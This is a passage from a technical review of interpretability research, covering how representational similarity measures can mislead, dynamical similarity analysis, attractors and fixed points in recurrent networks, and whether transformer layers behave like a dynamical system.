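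Part of their evidence came from 78 vision models. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had geometries more similar to one another than the models that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image and its caption, they found the nearest other images in the vision model and the nearest other captions in the language model, and counted how many of these came from the same pairs. Better language models agreed more with vision models. Other researchers had already found that a language model could caption images when a single linear map converted a vision model's output into input for the language model. This is a different kind of evidence, because a linear map can undo a stretch and so would easily connect A and C.

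Huh and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the representations of models that learn from different senses may never match completely. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

In 2026 several groups looked harder at the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher scores by chance. If two networks have d₁ and d₂ units and their activations are pure, unrelated noise, one might expect the top of the CKA fraction to be near zero. With n stimuli, its expected value (after dividing by the usual (n − 1)²) is instead

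d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Two representations that are pure noise, with as many units as stimuli, have a CKA of about 0.5. Deeper models are also more likely to look similar by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score s:

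calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

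Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the nearest neighbours match in much detail. The original comparison used 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours, so an item's neighbours were the closest 1% of the collection. In a collection this small, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle of any kind, and both models will select it because nothing closer is available. With millions of pairs, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

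They tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million pairs. The share of common neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored roughly 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so the larger size alone doesn't explain the drop. When they set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

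More informative captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but on a standard set of labelled photographs the gain stopped at captions of 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement then reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which activations vary most, and here three directions carried 80% of the weight. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Among the newer ones, agreement with vision models partly continued to rise with scores on tests of text prediction and common sense, but it levelled off at higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

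Even training may matter less than the original result suggested. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks of similar design may score high because they pass on much of the geometry of their shared input, and raw CKA also overstates the similarity of wide networks. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

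While some researchers have become more cautious, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to and that different measures give inconsistent results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) starts from this inconsistency. It treats each measure as a criterion that two models may pass or fail, and describes what they share by listing all the criteria they pass. This seems a better way to report such results than asking whether models converge. The experiments so far support a good deal of agreement between models trained on the same kind of data, and agreement on broad categories between vision and language models.

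Matching geometry also does not establish that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis does not adequately explain what determines a representation's content. If two networks both responded to face-like electrical outlets as they do to faces, their geometries could match perfectly without showing what either network represents. The paper suggests that strengthening the hypothesis would require examining what the representations do in a task.

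### Large signals and important signals

RSA and CKA give more weight to properties that change the activations a lot. This can make comparisons misleading, because the properties a network relies on most don't always account for the most variance in its activations.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two unrelated yes-or-no features of its input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to compute the easy feature, while the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step computed both as linear classifications of the same activations. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in those activations, and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

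To see how this affects RSA, suppose for simplicity that the two features lie along perpendicular axes. If two inputs that differ only in the hard feature are a squared distance of 1 apart, the tenfold difference in variance means that two that differ only in the easy feature are 10 apart, and two that differ in both are 11 apart. The easy feature therefore largely determines the order of the distances, and the hard feature changes them only slightly. This is the same stretch as in network C, but here it results from training.

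The resulting comparisons can be misleading enough to put networks into the wrong groups. RSA rated a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature as very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. It also rated networks trained on several hard tasks as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

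Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features they learn first take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest has to do with the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by drawing its intermediate boundaries in several places. These solutions give the same answers, but no linear map turns one into another, so two networks can compute the same feature with activations that don't match. Lampinen and two of these colleagues first reported the experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also found similar biases towards features that were more common in the training data or came at particular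 positions in a sequence.

Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate state has a definite meaning but looks like noise to anyone without the key. No trained network is likely to work this way, partly because the method is slow. But homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute systematically without any readable geometry.

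The choice of stimuli can also mislead. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every tool lies on a white table. A network that recognises only backgrounds will separate the photographs into the same two groups as a person who recognises animals and tools, and RSA will rate their representations as highly similar. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) summarises a finding by Marin Dujmović and colleagues that measures of this kind can respond to representations that play no relevant part in a system's computation. A researcher can guard against the simplest cases by photographing animals on tables and tools on grass, but only after identifying the background as a possible confound.

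The choice of stimuli can also change the result without any confound. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a score for how much vision models agree about a single image. Choosing images by this score was enough to change how well vision models appeared to match language models. Any single figure for the similarity of two models is therefore specific to the inputs used.

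### Comparing how states change

Two recurrent networks can also have the same geometry while following different rules. For example, one system might halve its state at every step, moving from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. A second system also starts at 1 and would stay there, but an outside input subtracts 0.5 and then 0.25. Both pass through the same states, so they are identical on any measure of geometry. If 0.1 is added to the starting state, however, the disturbance shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025 in the first system but stays at 0.1 in the second.

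Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares the rules. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, begin with recordings of two systems over time. They describe each moment by the current state together with a number of earlier ones, because a complicated nonlinear system can behave almost linearly in a large enough description. For each system they then fit a matrix A that predicts the next description from the present one. The distance between the systems is

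d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. The matrix C appears on both sides of A₂ because a change of coordinates affects both what goes into a rule and what comes out.

Ostrow and colleagues used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare 240 recurrent networks of four designs. The networks had learned to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, and earlier work had shown that they all solved this task with equivalent dynamics. A geometric measure that rotates one set of points to fit another still grouped the networks by design. With DSA, nearly all the distances between networks were close to zero.

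The reverse case used three networks that made the same kind of decision by different dynamics, with inputs tuned until the networks' average paths were indistinguishable. DSA still distinguished them because each network had internal noise, and its response to these small random disturbances revealed its rule, as the added 0.1 did above.

Guilhot and colleagues tested DSA against CKA and the rotation-based measure on recurrent networks that had practised different parts of a compound task before learning the whole. The more parts a network had practised, the closer its dynamics should have been to those of a network trained freely on the whole task. Only DSA ranked the networks in this order. On simulated noisy systems, however, DSA did only very slightly better than the other measures, and its distances stayed further from zero than theirs even when the underlying dynamics were the same.

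One problem with DSA is that it can report a difference between two systems whose dynamics are the same by the usual mathematical standard, conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if one can relabel every state of the first as a state of the second so that running the first system and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then running the second. For example, the rules x → x/2 and y → y/8 are conjugate under the relabelling y = x³. Starting from x = 2, halving and then cubing gives 1, and so does cubing and then dividing by 8. But a linear fit gives 0.5 for one system and 0.125 for the other, and no rotation turns one number into the other, so DSA will report a difference.

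Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, prove that this kind of failure is general and that the opposite failure also occurs. Rotations that correspond to no relabelling of states can make systems that are not conjugate look the same. Their alternative searches only among matrices that a real relabelling could produce. It worked well on one class of simple one-variable systems, but they had supplied a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and for a large network nobody would know which family to try.

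Conjugacy may also not always be the right standard. If the states x and y above were memories, one would lose half its strength at each step and the other would lose seven-eighths. A researcher interested in how long the memories last would probably treat the two systems as different, as DSA does.

Outside inputs also complicate the comparison, because they change a system's path without being part of its rule. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) extends DSA to separate the two before comparing them. The method is still unsuitable for an ordinary transformer, because it fits one rule to all the steps, whereas a transformer applies different weights at each layer. A single matrix fitted to the transformer's layer trajectory would be an average over many rules.

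### What the measures remain good for

Lampinen and colleagues think representational analysis is still worth doing. In their experiments, the easy features affected the network's output, and the networks that RSA grouped together shared a computation. But systems with a high similarity score may still differ in some of what they compute, and systems with a low score may still have some computations in common. The features that dominate a network's activations can also affect its later learning, because the network tends to build on them when it learns a new task.

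They add that if systems can compute the same thing with such different activations, the frequent agreement between their geometries is more interesting. The geometries may agree only because the easiest features dominate in every system. But efficient computation, or the learning process itself, may also leave networks with few workable solutions, in which case the agreement could help researchers identify those constraints.

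Lampinen and colleagues recommend following up a similarity with an intervention, such as changing the shared feature and seeing whether both networks' behaviour changes. They warn that this has some of the same bias, because researchers usually intervene on features that a variance-based method has already picked out. A strong intervention can also mask the effect of other features that normally contribute to the same behaviour. They suggest starting from the behaviour and looking for features until the known ones account for all of it. In their small network, this would have immediately revealed the missing feature, since the dominant signal explained only one of the two outputs.

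## How do attractors explain recurrent networks?

Researchers can show that two networks follow similar rules without knowing how those rules accomplish the networks' tasks. For recurrent networks, which apply one rule at every step, researchers often work this out by finding the network's attractors. For example, a network that has to remember which of two buttons someone pressed could have one attractor for each button. After the press, its activity would settle into that button's attractor and stay there. In the 1980s, researchers built networks around attractors they chose in advance. More recently, they have trained networks on a task and then looked for the attractors that formed.

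### Hopfield's memory network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recovers a stored item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. Each unit has two possible states, written here as +1 and −1. The units update one at a time, in random order. When unit i updates, it adds up its input from the other units:

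hᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the state of unit j and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between i and j. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it keeps its state if the total is zero.

To store a pattern, one sets the weight of each connection to the product of the two connected units' values in that pattern. The weight is +1 if the values are equal and −1 if they are opposite. To store several patterns, one sets each weight to the sum of the products from all the patterns. No unit connects to itself.

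Such a network has to settle, because there is a quantity, the energy, that no update can raise:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

If unit i changes its state by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −hᵢΔsᵢ, where hᵢ is the unit's input. A unit only changes in the direction of its input, so hᵢ and Δsᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. The network can't return to a state it has left, because the energy would have to rise. Since it has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing.

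Suppose three units store the pattern (+1, −1, +1). The connection between the first and third units is +1, and the other two connections are −1. If the network starts at (+1, +1, +1), its energy is 1. The second unit's input is −1 − 1 = −2, so the unit flips to −1. The other two units have inputs of zero and stay as they are. The network has reached the stored pattern, its energy is −3, and no unit will change again.

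The mirror pattern (−1, +1, −1) also has an energy of −3. Reversing every unit leaves each product sᵢsⱼ unchanged, so storing a pattern also stores its mirror image. The other six states all have an energy of 1, and each leads to the stable pattern that differs from it in one place.

Larger networks can store more patterns, but the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield found that a network of N units could hold about 0.15N random patterns before recall became poor. With 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen patterns, about half moved to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest moved to quite different states. Some attractors also matched no stored pattern. In networks of 30 units with five patterns, about 10% of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

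The energy argument depends on units updating one at a time. If two units with a connection of +1 start at (+1, −1) and update together, they will swap states forever. It also requires each connection to have the same strength in both directions. Hopfield dropped this second condition in simulations with random connections. The networks usually still settled, but a few alternated between two states or wandered chaotically within a small region. Training rarely produces symmetric connections, so a trained recurrent network usually comes with no such guarantee. (A later version of Hopfield's network, with continuous values, has an update of the same form as a transformer's attention operation.)

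### What different attractors can remember

Khona and Fiete distinguish two kinds of memory in a network like Hopfield's. The connections hold all the patterns for the long term, while the current activity holds one of them for the short term. Separate points can't hold a graded quantity such as an angle, but attractors can also form continuous shapes:

| Attractor | What the activity can hold | Example in the brain |
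|---|---|---|
| Separate points | one of several options | which of two actions a mouse is about to take |
| Line | an amount | how far the eyes have turned to one side |
| Ring | an angle | which way an animal's head is facing |
| Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | two angles | an animal's location within a repeating grid |

One unit is enough for a simple line attractor:

x(t+1) = w x(t) + u(t)

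If w is exactly 1, the unit adds each input u to a running total and keeps the total when the input stops. After 100 steps without input, only 37% of the total remains if w is 0.99, and the total grows to 2.7 times its size if w is 1.01. A line attractor of this kind therefore needs precise tuning. A ring attractor can rely on symmetry instead, because a bump of activity is equally stable anywhere on the ring if every unit has the same pattern of connections to its neighbours.

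After a push away from a line or ring attractor, the state returns to it, but after a push along it, the state stays at its new position, so no single point on it is an attractor by itself. This lets the network add up its inputs, but noise also accumulates and makes the state drift. According to Khona and Fiete, the variance of this drift is proportional to time and inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Separate point attractors avoid this problem because the state returns to the same point after a small disturbance.

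Khona and Fiete look for neural activity that stays on a simple shape as one sign of an attractor, but this isn't enough by itself. An animal running back and forth along a track might produce a line of neural activity just because its surroundings vary along a line. They put most weight on whether the same states persist without that input from the surroundings.

The circuit that holds the eyes still passes these tests well. Its neurons keep firing at a steady rate in the dark, when vision can't correct the eyes' position. Briefly injecting current into a single neuron produces no lasting activity, but blocking the connections between neurons makes the memory fade, so the persistence comes from the network. In the rodent head-direction circuit, activity returns to a ring after natural disturbances, and the ring persists during REM sleep, when the animal sees no landmarks.

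Some of the best evidence for attractors that are separate points comes from mice that have to wait before choosing one of two actions. Researchers briefly silenced part of the premotor cortex during the wait. The activity then either returned to its original course or switched to the other end point, in which case the mouse made the wrong choice. Khona and Fiete find the evidence less complete for circuits with more than two separate attractors, so Hopfield's model has less direct support in the brain than the ring does.

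### Finding fixed points in a trained network

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to search a trained network for its fixed points. For a network with the update rule h(t+1) = F(h(t), u), it works like this:

1. Run the network on its task and save a sample of the states that it passes through.
2. Choose an input u and hold it constant, often at zero.
3. Starting from each saved state, adjust the state, but not the weights, to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h, u) − h‖². This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step.
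4. Keep the states where q is zero, which are fixed points, and those where it is very small, which are slow points.
5. Calculate the Jacobian at each of these points and use its eigenvalues to find the directions in which a disturbance decays, grows or, where the absolute value is close to 1, lasts a long time. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation.

Simply running the network finds stable points but misses unstable ones. In the earlier one-variable example, running the system from 0.1 leads to the attractor at 1, but minimising q from 0.1 leads to the unstable point at 0.

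Unstable fixed points can be important because they help determine which attractor a state reaches. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. They found eight attractors, one for each possible combination of pulses. They also found 16 saddles, which are fixed points that are stable in every direction but one, and two fixed points that had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

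To test whether the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of a pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses carried the state closer to a saddle, until the state crossed over to the other memory. The saddle thus marked the threshold for changing the memory. Nobody had designed the network to work this way. Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them.

### How a line attractor adds up a review

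The networks in these first experiments did artificial tasks. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, on three collections of text: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then analysed the best network of each type on each collection.

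In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variance in activity. When the researchers removed the input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. The curve's direction matched the network's output weights, so the state's position along the curve corresponded to how positive or negative the network's answer was.

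The eigenvalues measure how long the network's memory lasts. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of |1/ln|λ|| words, the number of words over which an effect falls to about 37% of its original size. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. A typical Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review, about 84% of the first word's effect would remain along the slowest direction and 17% along each of the next two.

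Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word x after k more words is approximately

λᵏ (ℓ · Jx) r

Here Jx is the immediate change the word makes to the state, while ℓ and r are the left and right eigenvectors for the slowest direction. The product ℓ · Jx measures how much of this change lasts, and r gives the direction of the lasting part, which was along the curve of fixed points. The product was positive for positive words, negative for negative words, and near zero for neutral words.

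Suppose "delicious" moves the state by +0.5 and "mediocre" moves it by −0.3. As the network reads "The food was delicious but the service was mediocre", the state moves to +0.5, stays close to that value through "but the service was", and ends near +0.2, which is mildly positive. The same words in another order would give almost the same final state.

The network was therefore doing something close to counting positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that it also handled phrases such as "not bad", because the more complex recurrent networks were a few percentage points more accurate than a simple classifier that ignores word order. Their results support this on Yelp, where the simple classifier scored 93.4% and the GRU 95.8%. But on IMDB the simple classifier scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks, and on the Stanford sentences the best recurrent network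 led by only half a point. So on two of the three collections, accuracy is little evidence that the networks did much more than count.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) later looked for the missing mechanism in a toy task, where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. It again found a line of slow points in a GRU, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. It linked the temporary effects of "extremely" and "not" to other eigenvalues, associated with faster decay.

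*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises work showing that the attractors for N categories form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. This shape is a line for two categories, because only the balance between them matters, and a triangle for three.

The line attractor explains the network's behavior without reproducing it exactly. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point had a single-step error of around 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM.

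### How inputs change the attractors

In the sentiment networks, words move the state along a fixed line, but an input can also change which attractors exist. A change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points is one kind of bifurcation. Adding an input u to the earlier one-variable rule shows how it works:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.25(x(t) − x(t)³ + u)

Suppose the system starts at −1, one of its two attractors when u = 0. An input of 0.3 moves that attractor to about −0.79, and the state follows it but returns to −1 when the input stops. As the input increases, this attractor and the unstable point approach each other. At about 0.385 they merge and disappear, leaving only the positive attractor. An input of 0.5 therefore moves the state towards about 1.19. If this input lasts 20 steps, the state crosses zero and continues to 1 after the input stops, but if it lasts 19 steps, the state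 falls back to −1. This one variable can thus store a single bit, which a long enough input can change.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines how networks use such changes to do several tasks. In the simplest example, a network received a direction on a circle, held it in memory after the stimulus disappeared, and reported it when another input changed. During the memory period, the network had an approximate ring attractor, and the stimulus determined the state's position on it. The network also had a ring during the response period, but this one affected the output.

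These could have been two separate rings, or one ring that the change of input had rotated. To find out, the researchers blended the memory inputs into the response inputs in steps of 5% and looked for fixed points at each step. They found a ring at every step, and it moved smoothly, so they concluded that the network used the same ring to remember and to respond.

They then trained a network on both this task and a version that required the opposite direction. While the stimulus was on, an unstable point separated two stable points, and the state went to a different stable point for each task. After the stimulus ended, both tasks used the same ring, so the network only had to put the state in a different place on it and didn't need a second memory for opposite directions.

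Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable arrangements dynamical motifs. They also found motifs in networks trained on 15 tasks. When units could have only positive activity, specific clusters of units implemented specific motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that depended on it. Networks could also learn new tasks quickly by rearranging motifs they already had. Much larger networks without noise shared motifs as well, so a shortage of units doesn't seem to explain the sharing.

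Something similar may happen in monkeys. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity carried task information in more than one task. This doesn't yet show that the monkeys reuse attractors, because activity can stay within a subspace without being stable there.

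### Slow points and changing inputs

Many of the "fixed points" in these studies aren't strictly fixed. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required it to store two numbers. The network stored them on a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points, whereas in a perfect solution the sheet would be flat and made entirely of fixed points. A trial lasted about 30 seconds of simulated time, and they had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to see clearly how the state drifted along the sheet. The drift hardly matters for this task, but it means that the attractor explanation holds only for a limited time, so a network that seems to have a line attractor over 200 words may not have one over 20,000.

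A slow point can also remain where there is no fixed point. In the one-variable example, an input of 0.4 is just enough to eliminate the negative attractor, but the state still takes dozens of steps to pass the place where the attractor was. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost. A researcher who watched the system for only twenty steps could easily mistake the ghost for an attractor.

Changing inputs are a more serious problem, because a network's fixed points depend on its input. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to produce a wave at any of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. Each input created its own fixed point. The network's state circled this point instead of settling there, and the eigenvalues at the point closely predicted the wave's frequency.

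Driscoll and colleagues could analyse each period of a task separately because the inputs stayed constant within it. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of test systems for such methods, includes the same 15 tasks partly for this reason. A network that reads a review receives a new word at every step, so its input is never constant. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero, which was very close to the average word input. This is a reasonable substitute for a run of neutral words, but less so for a passage full of strong opinions.

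### When equally good networks work differently

A correct account of one network may not apply to the next. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks with identical settings on three tasks that involved comparing stimuli or reproducing time intervals. The networks gave the same outputs in training but had qualitatively different dynamics, a phenomenon called solution degeneracy. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between brain-like rhythms. Depending on their initial weights, some did so by changing the strength of their units' oscillations, and others by changing the oscillations' timing and therefore how they cancelled or reinforced one another.

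Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks to find out what controls the amount of degeneracy. They used four tasks: remembering pulses, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing waves, and tracking position from movement. They measured how much the networks differed in three respects:

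- **Behaviour:** how much their errors varied on trials or delays twice as long as those in training.
- **Dynamics:** their average distance by dynamical similarity analysis.
- **Weights:** how far apart their connections were after the best possible matching of units.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. For example, networks that had to remember pulses on 32 channels had more similar dynamics than networks with only three channels to remember. The dynamics could be more alike because there are fewer ways to do a harder task. Huang and colleagues suggest that the weights differ more because a hard task moves them further from their random starting values. Training that changed a network's internal features more had the same two effects. Larger networks and constraints on the structure of the weights reduced the differences in all three respects.

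Requiring an additional output also made networks more alike. In the task with two pulses, a network normally outputs only which pulse was larger. When it also had to output the size of the difference, it developed additional line attractors, and the dynamics of separately trained networks became more similar. Anyone looking for a shared mechanism can therefore choose a task that fewer mechanisms can solve. The results on dynamics, however, depend on the reliability of dynamical similarity analysis.

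Even when many networks reach the same solution, the task may not require it, because ordinary training may favour some solutions over others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained a series of networks on the same task and penalised each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. On every task tested, the alternative networks kept track of information without using fixed-point attractors or slow points. They tended to hold it in constantly changing patterns of activity, and some did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside their training.

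A recurrent network can remember an input without storing it in an attractor. In a row of 50 units where each unit copies the previous unit's value at every step, a pulse of +1 or −1 travels down the row and remains available for 50 steps. The only fixed point is the state where every unit is zero, and all the eigenvalues there are zero. This network would therefore have no memory according to the time-constant formula used for the sentiment networks.

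## Do a transformer's layers form a dynamical system?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer applies each of its layers once and then stops. Many researchers still treat depth as time and the residual stream as the state of a dynamical system. This lets them ask how fast the state moves and whether disturbances grow, but it is much less clear that the concept of an attractor applies.

### Layers as steps of a differential equation

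Layer k of a transformer changes a token's activation by the rule

h(k+1) = h(k) + f_k(h(k))

where f_k is everything that the layer adds. (It also depends on the activations of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) A differential equation dh/ds = φ(h, s) gives the speed and direction of motion for every state h and time s. Euler's method solves it approximately, by taking short straight steps. With N steps between s = 0 and s = 1, each step is

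h(k+1) = h(k) + (1/N) φ(h(k), k/N)

The two rules are identical if f_k(h) = φ(h, k/N)/N. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) calls the residual update "mathematically equivalent" to an Euler step and infers that researchers can analyse the activations as a continuous trajectory. The equivalence is true but provides very little information, because for any finite list of layers one can choose a φ with the right values at those N moments. Even so, the network may not stay close to the equation's solution, because the steps may be too long.

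Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) showed in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that the gap between a residual network and the solution of the differential equation vanishes as the number of layers N grows, if each layer's addition and the difference between neighbouring layers both shrink like 1/N and there is a fixed limit on how strongly φ can stretch differences between states. At finite depth, the two agree exactly only in special cases, such as when the state moves in a straight line at constant speed.

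One of their counterexamples shows why neighbouring layers have to be alike. Each of the N layers has a single weight θ, which alternates between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, and adds θ²/N to the state. Every layer therefore adds 1/N, and the state rises by 1 in total. A differential equation that moves smoothly from one weight to the next has to pass through θ = 0, where it adds nothing, so its state rises by only 1/3. The gap is 2/3 however many layers the network has.

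A residual layer can also transform states in ways that no such equation can. With f(h) = −2h, a single layer turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. In one dimension, continuous paths that swapped these values would have to meet, and the equation would then have to give two different velocities for the same state and time. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer network whose paths crossed.

Trained networks may not meet the conditions. Sander and colleagues proved that gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers alike in networks with linear layers, if the layers start out alike and the initial error is small. But networks usually start with independent random weights. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that, with suitable scaling, such weights lead to a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise keeps changing the direction of motion. In *Scaling Properties of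 Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained residual networks with up to about 10,000 layers and found that the weights never followed the scaling that the usual equation assumes. With one common type of unit, the weights varied smoothly with depth, but the limit was a different equation. With another type, they jumped from layer to layer, and a stochastic equation described the network better. These networks weren't transformers, but there is little reason to expect an ordinary transformer to fit the usual equation better, since it has a few dozen layers and no factor of 1/N.

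*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites findings that a linear map can predict one layer's activations almost perfectly from the previous layer's. This doesn't establish that the motion is smooth, because a layer that added a small random vector to a large activation would pass the same test. The unchanged activation would already be a good prediction of that layer's output. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also starts from the Euler view, but reports that motion from layer to layer isn't enough to determine the computation.

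### Contraction without an attractor

The strict definition of an attractor does not apply to an ordinary transformer, because its layers differ and there are only a limited number of them. If f₁₂(h) = 0, layer 12 leaves the state h unchanged, but layer 13 applies a different function and may change it. Including the layer number in the state makes the rule formally the same at every step, so that (h, k) becomes (h + f_k(h), k + 1), but this system has no fixed point either because k always increases.

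A transformer's layers can still contract, meaning that they bring different states closer together. Suppose that

h(k+1) = 0.5h(k) + c_k

with c₀ = 1, c₁ = 2, c₂ = 3 and so on. Each layer taken by itself has a fixed point at 2c_k, but this target moves from 2 to 4 to 6. Two activations that start at 0 and 8 behave like this:

| Layers applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
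| First activation | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 6.13 | 8.06 |
| Second activation | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6.63 | 8.31 |
| Distance between them | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The distance between the two activations halves at every layer, but both keep changing, by almost 2 per layer by the end. If every c_k were 1, the distance would halve in the same way, but both activations would converge to 2, which would be an attractor of the repeated rule.

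So if the effect of pushing an activation fades over later layers, that is evidence of contraction but not of an attractor. An activation that changes less and less from layer to layer does not show contraction, because later layers that add almost nothing would also leave the effect of a push almost unchanged.

### Rotations and pushes in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for such behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They recorded the residual stream's 4,096 numbers, which they call units, at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They did this twice in each layer, before attention and before the second operation, which gave 64 sublayers. Activations grew with depth, and the state moved faster in the last third of the model. Most units were strongly correlated from one sublayer to the next, with correlations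 above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

They then plotted each unit's activation against its gradient, the rate at which it changes with depth. To count rotations, they measured the direction of each step along the path and added up the changes in direction. The mean was 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit. They compared the paths to unstable periodic orbits, loops that a system would follow forever if nothing disturbed it.

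But a fluctuating signal tends to rotate when plotted against its gradient, regardless of what produces it. The path moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the gradient is positive and the signal is rising, and left in the lower half, where the signal is falling. A signal that goes up and down therefore tends to go round clockwise. The number of rotations is not unusual either. If the gradient at each point is estimated from the points on either side, a random walk of 64 points with independent, normally distributed steps makes about 11 rotations, because the path can change direction at 62 places and turns by an average of √2/8 of a full circle at each.

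The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. If Fernando and Guitchounts recalculated the gradients after each shuffle, the shuffled signals should also have rotated many times, because they go up and down too. If they moved each gradient together with its activation, the average rotation would be zero for any data, because every shuffled order is as likely as its reverse, which rotates equally far in the opposite direction. They don't say which they did, but a result near zero fits the second method. A random walk with the same step sizes would have been a more useful comparison.

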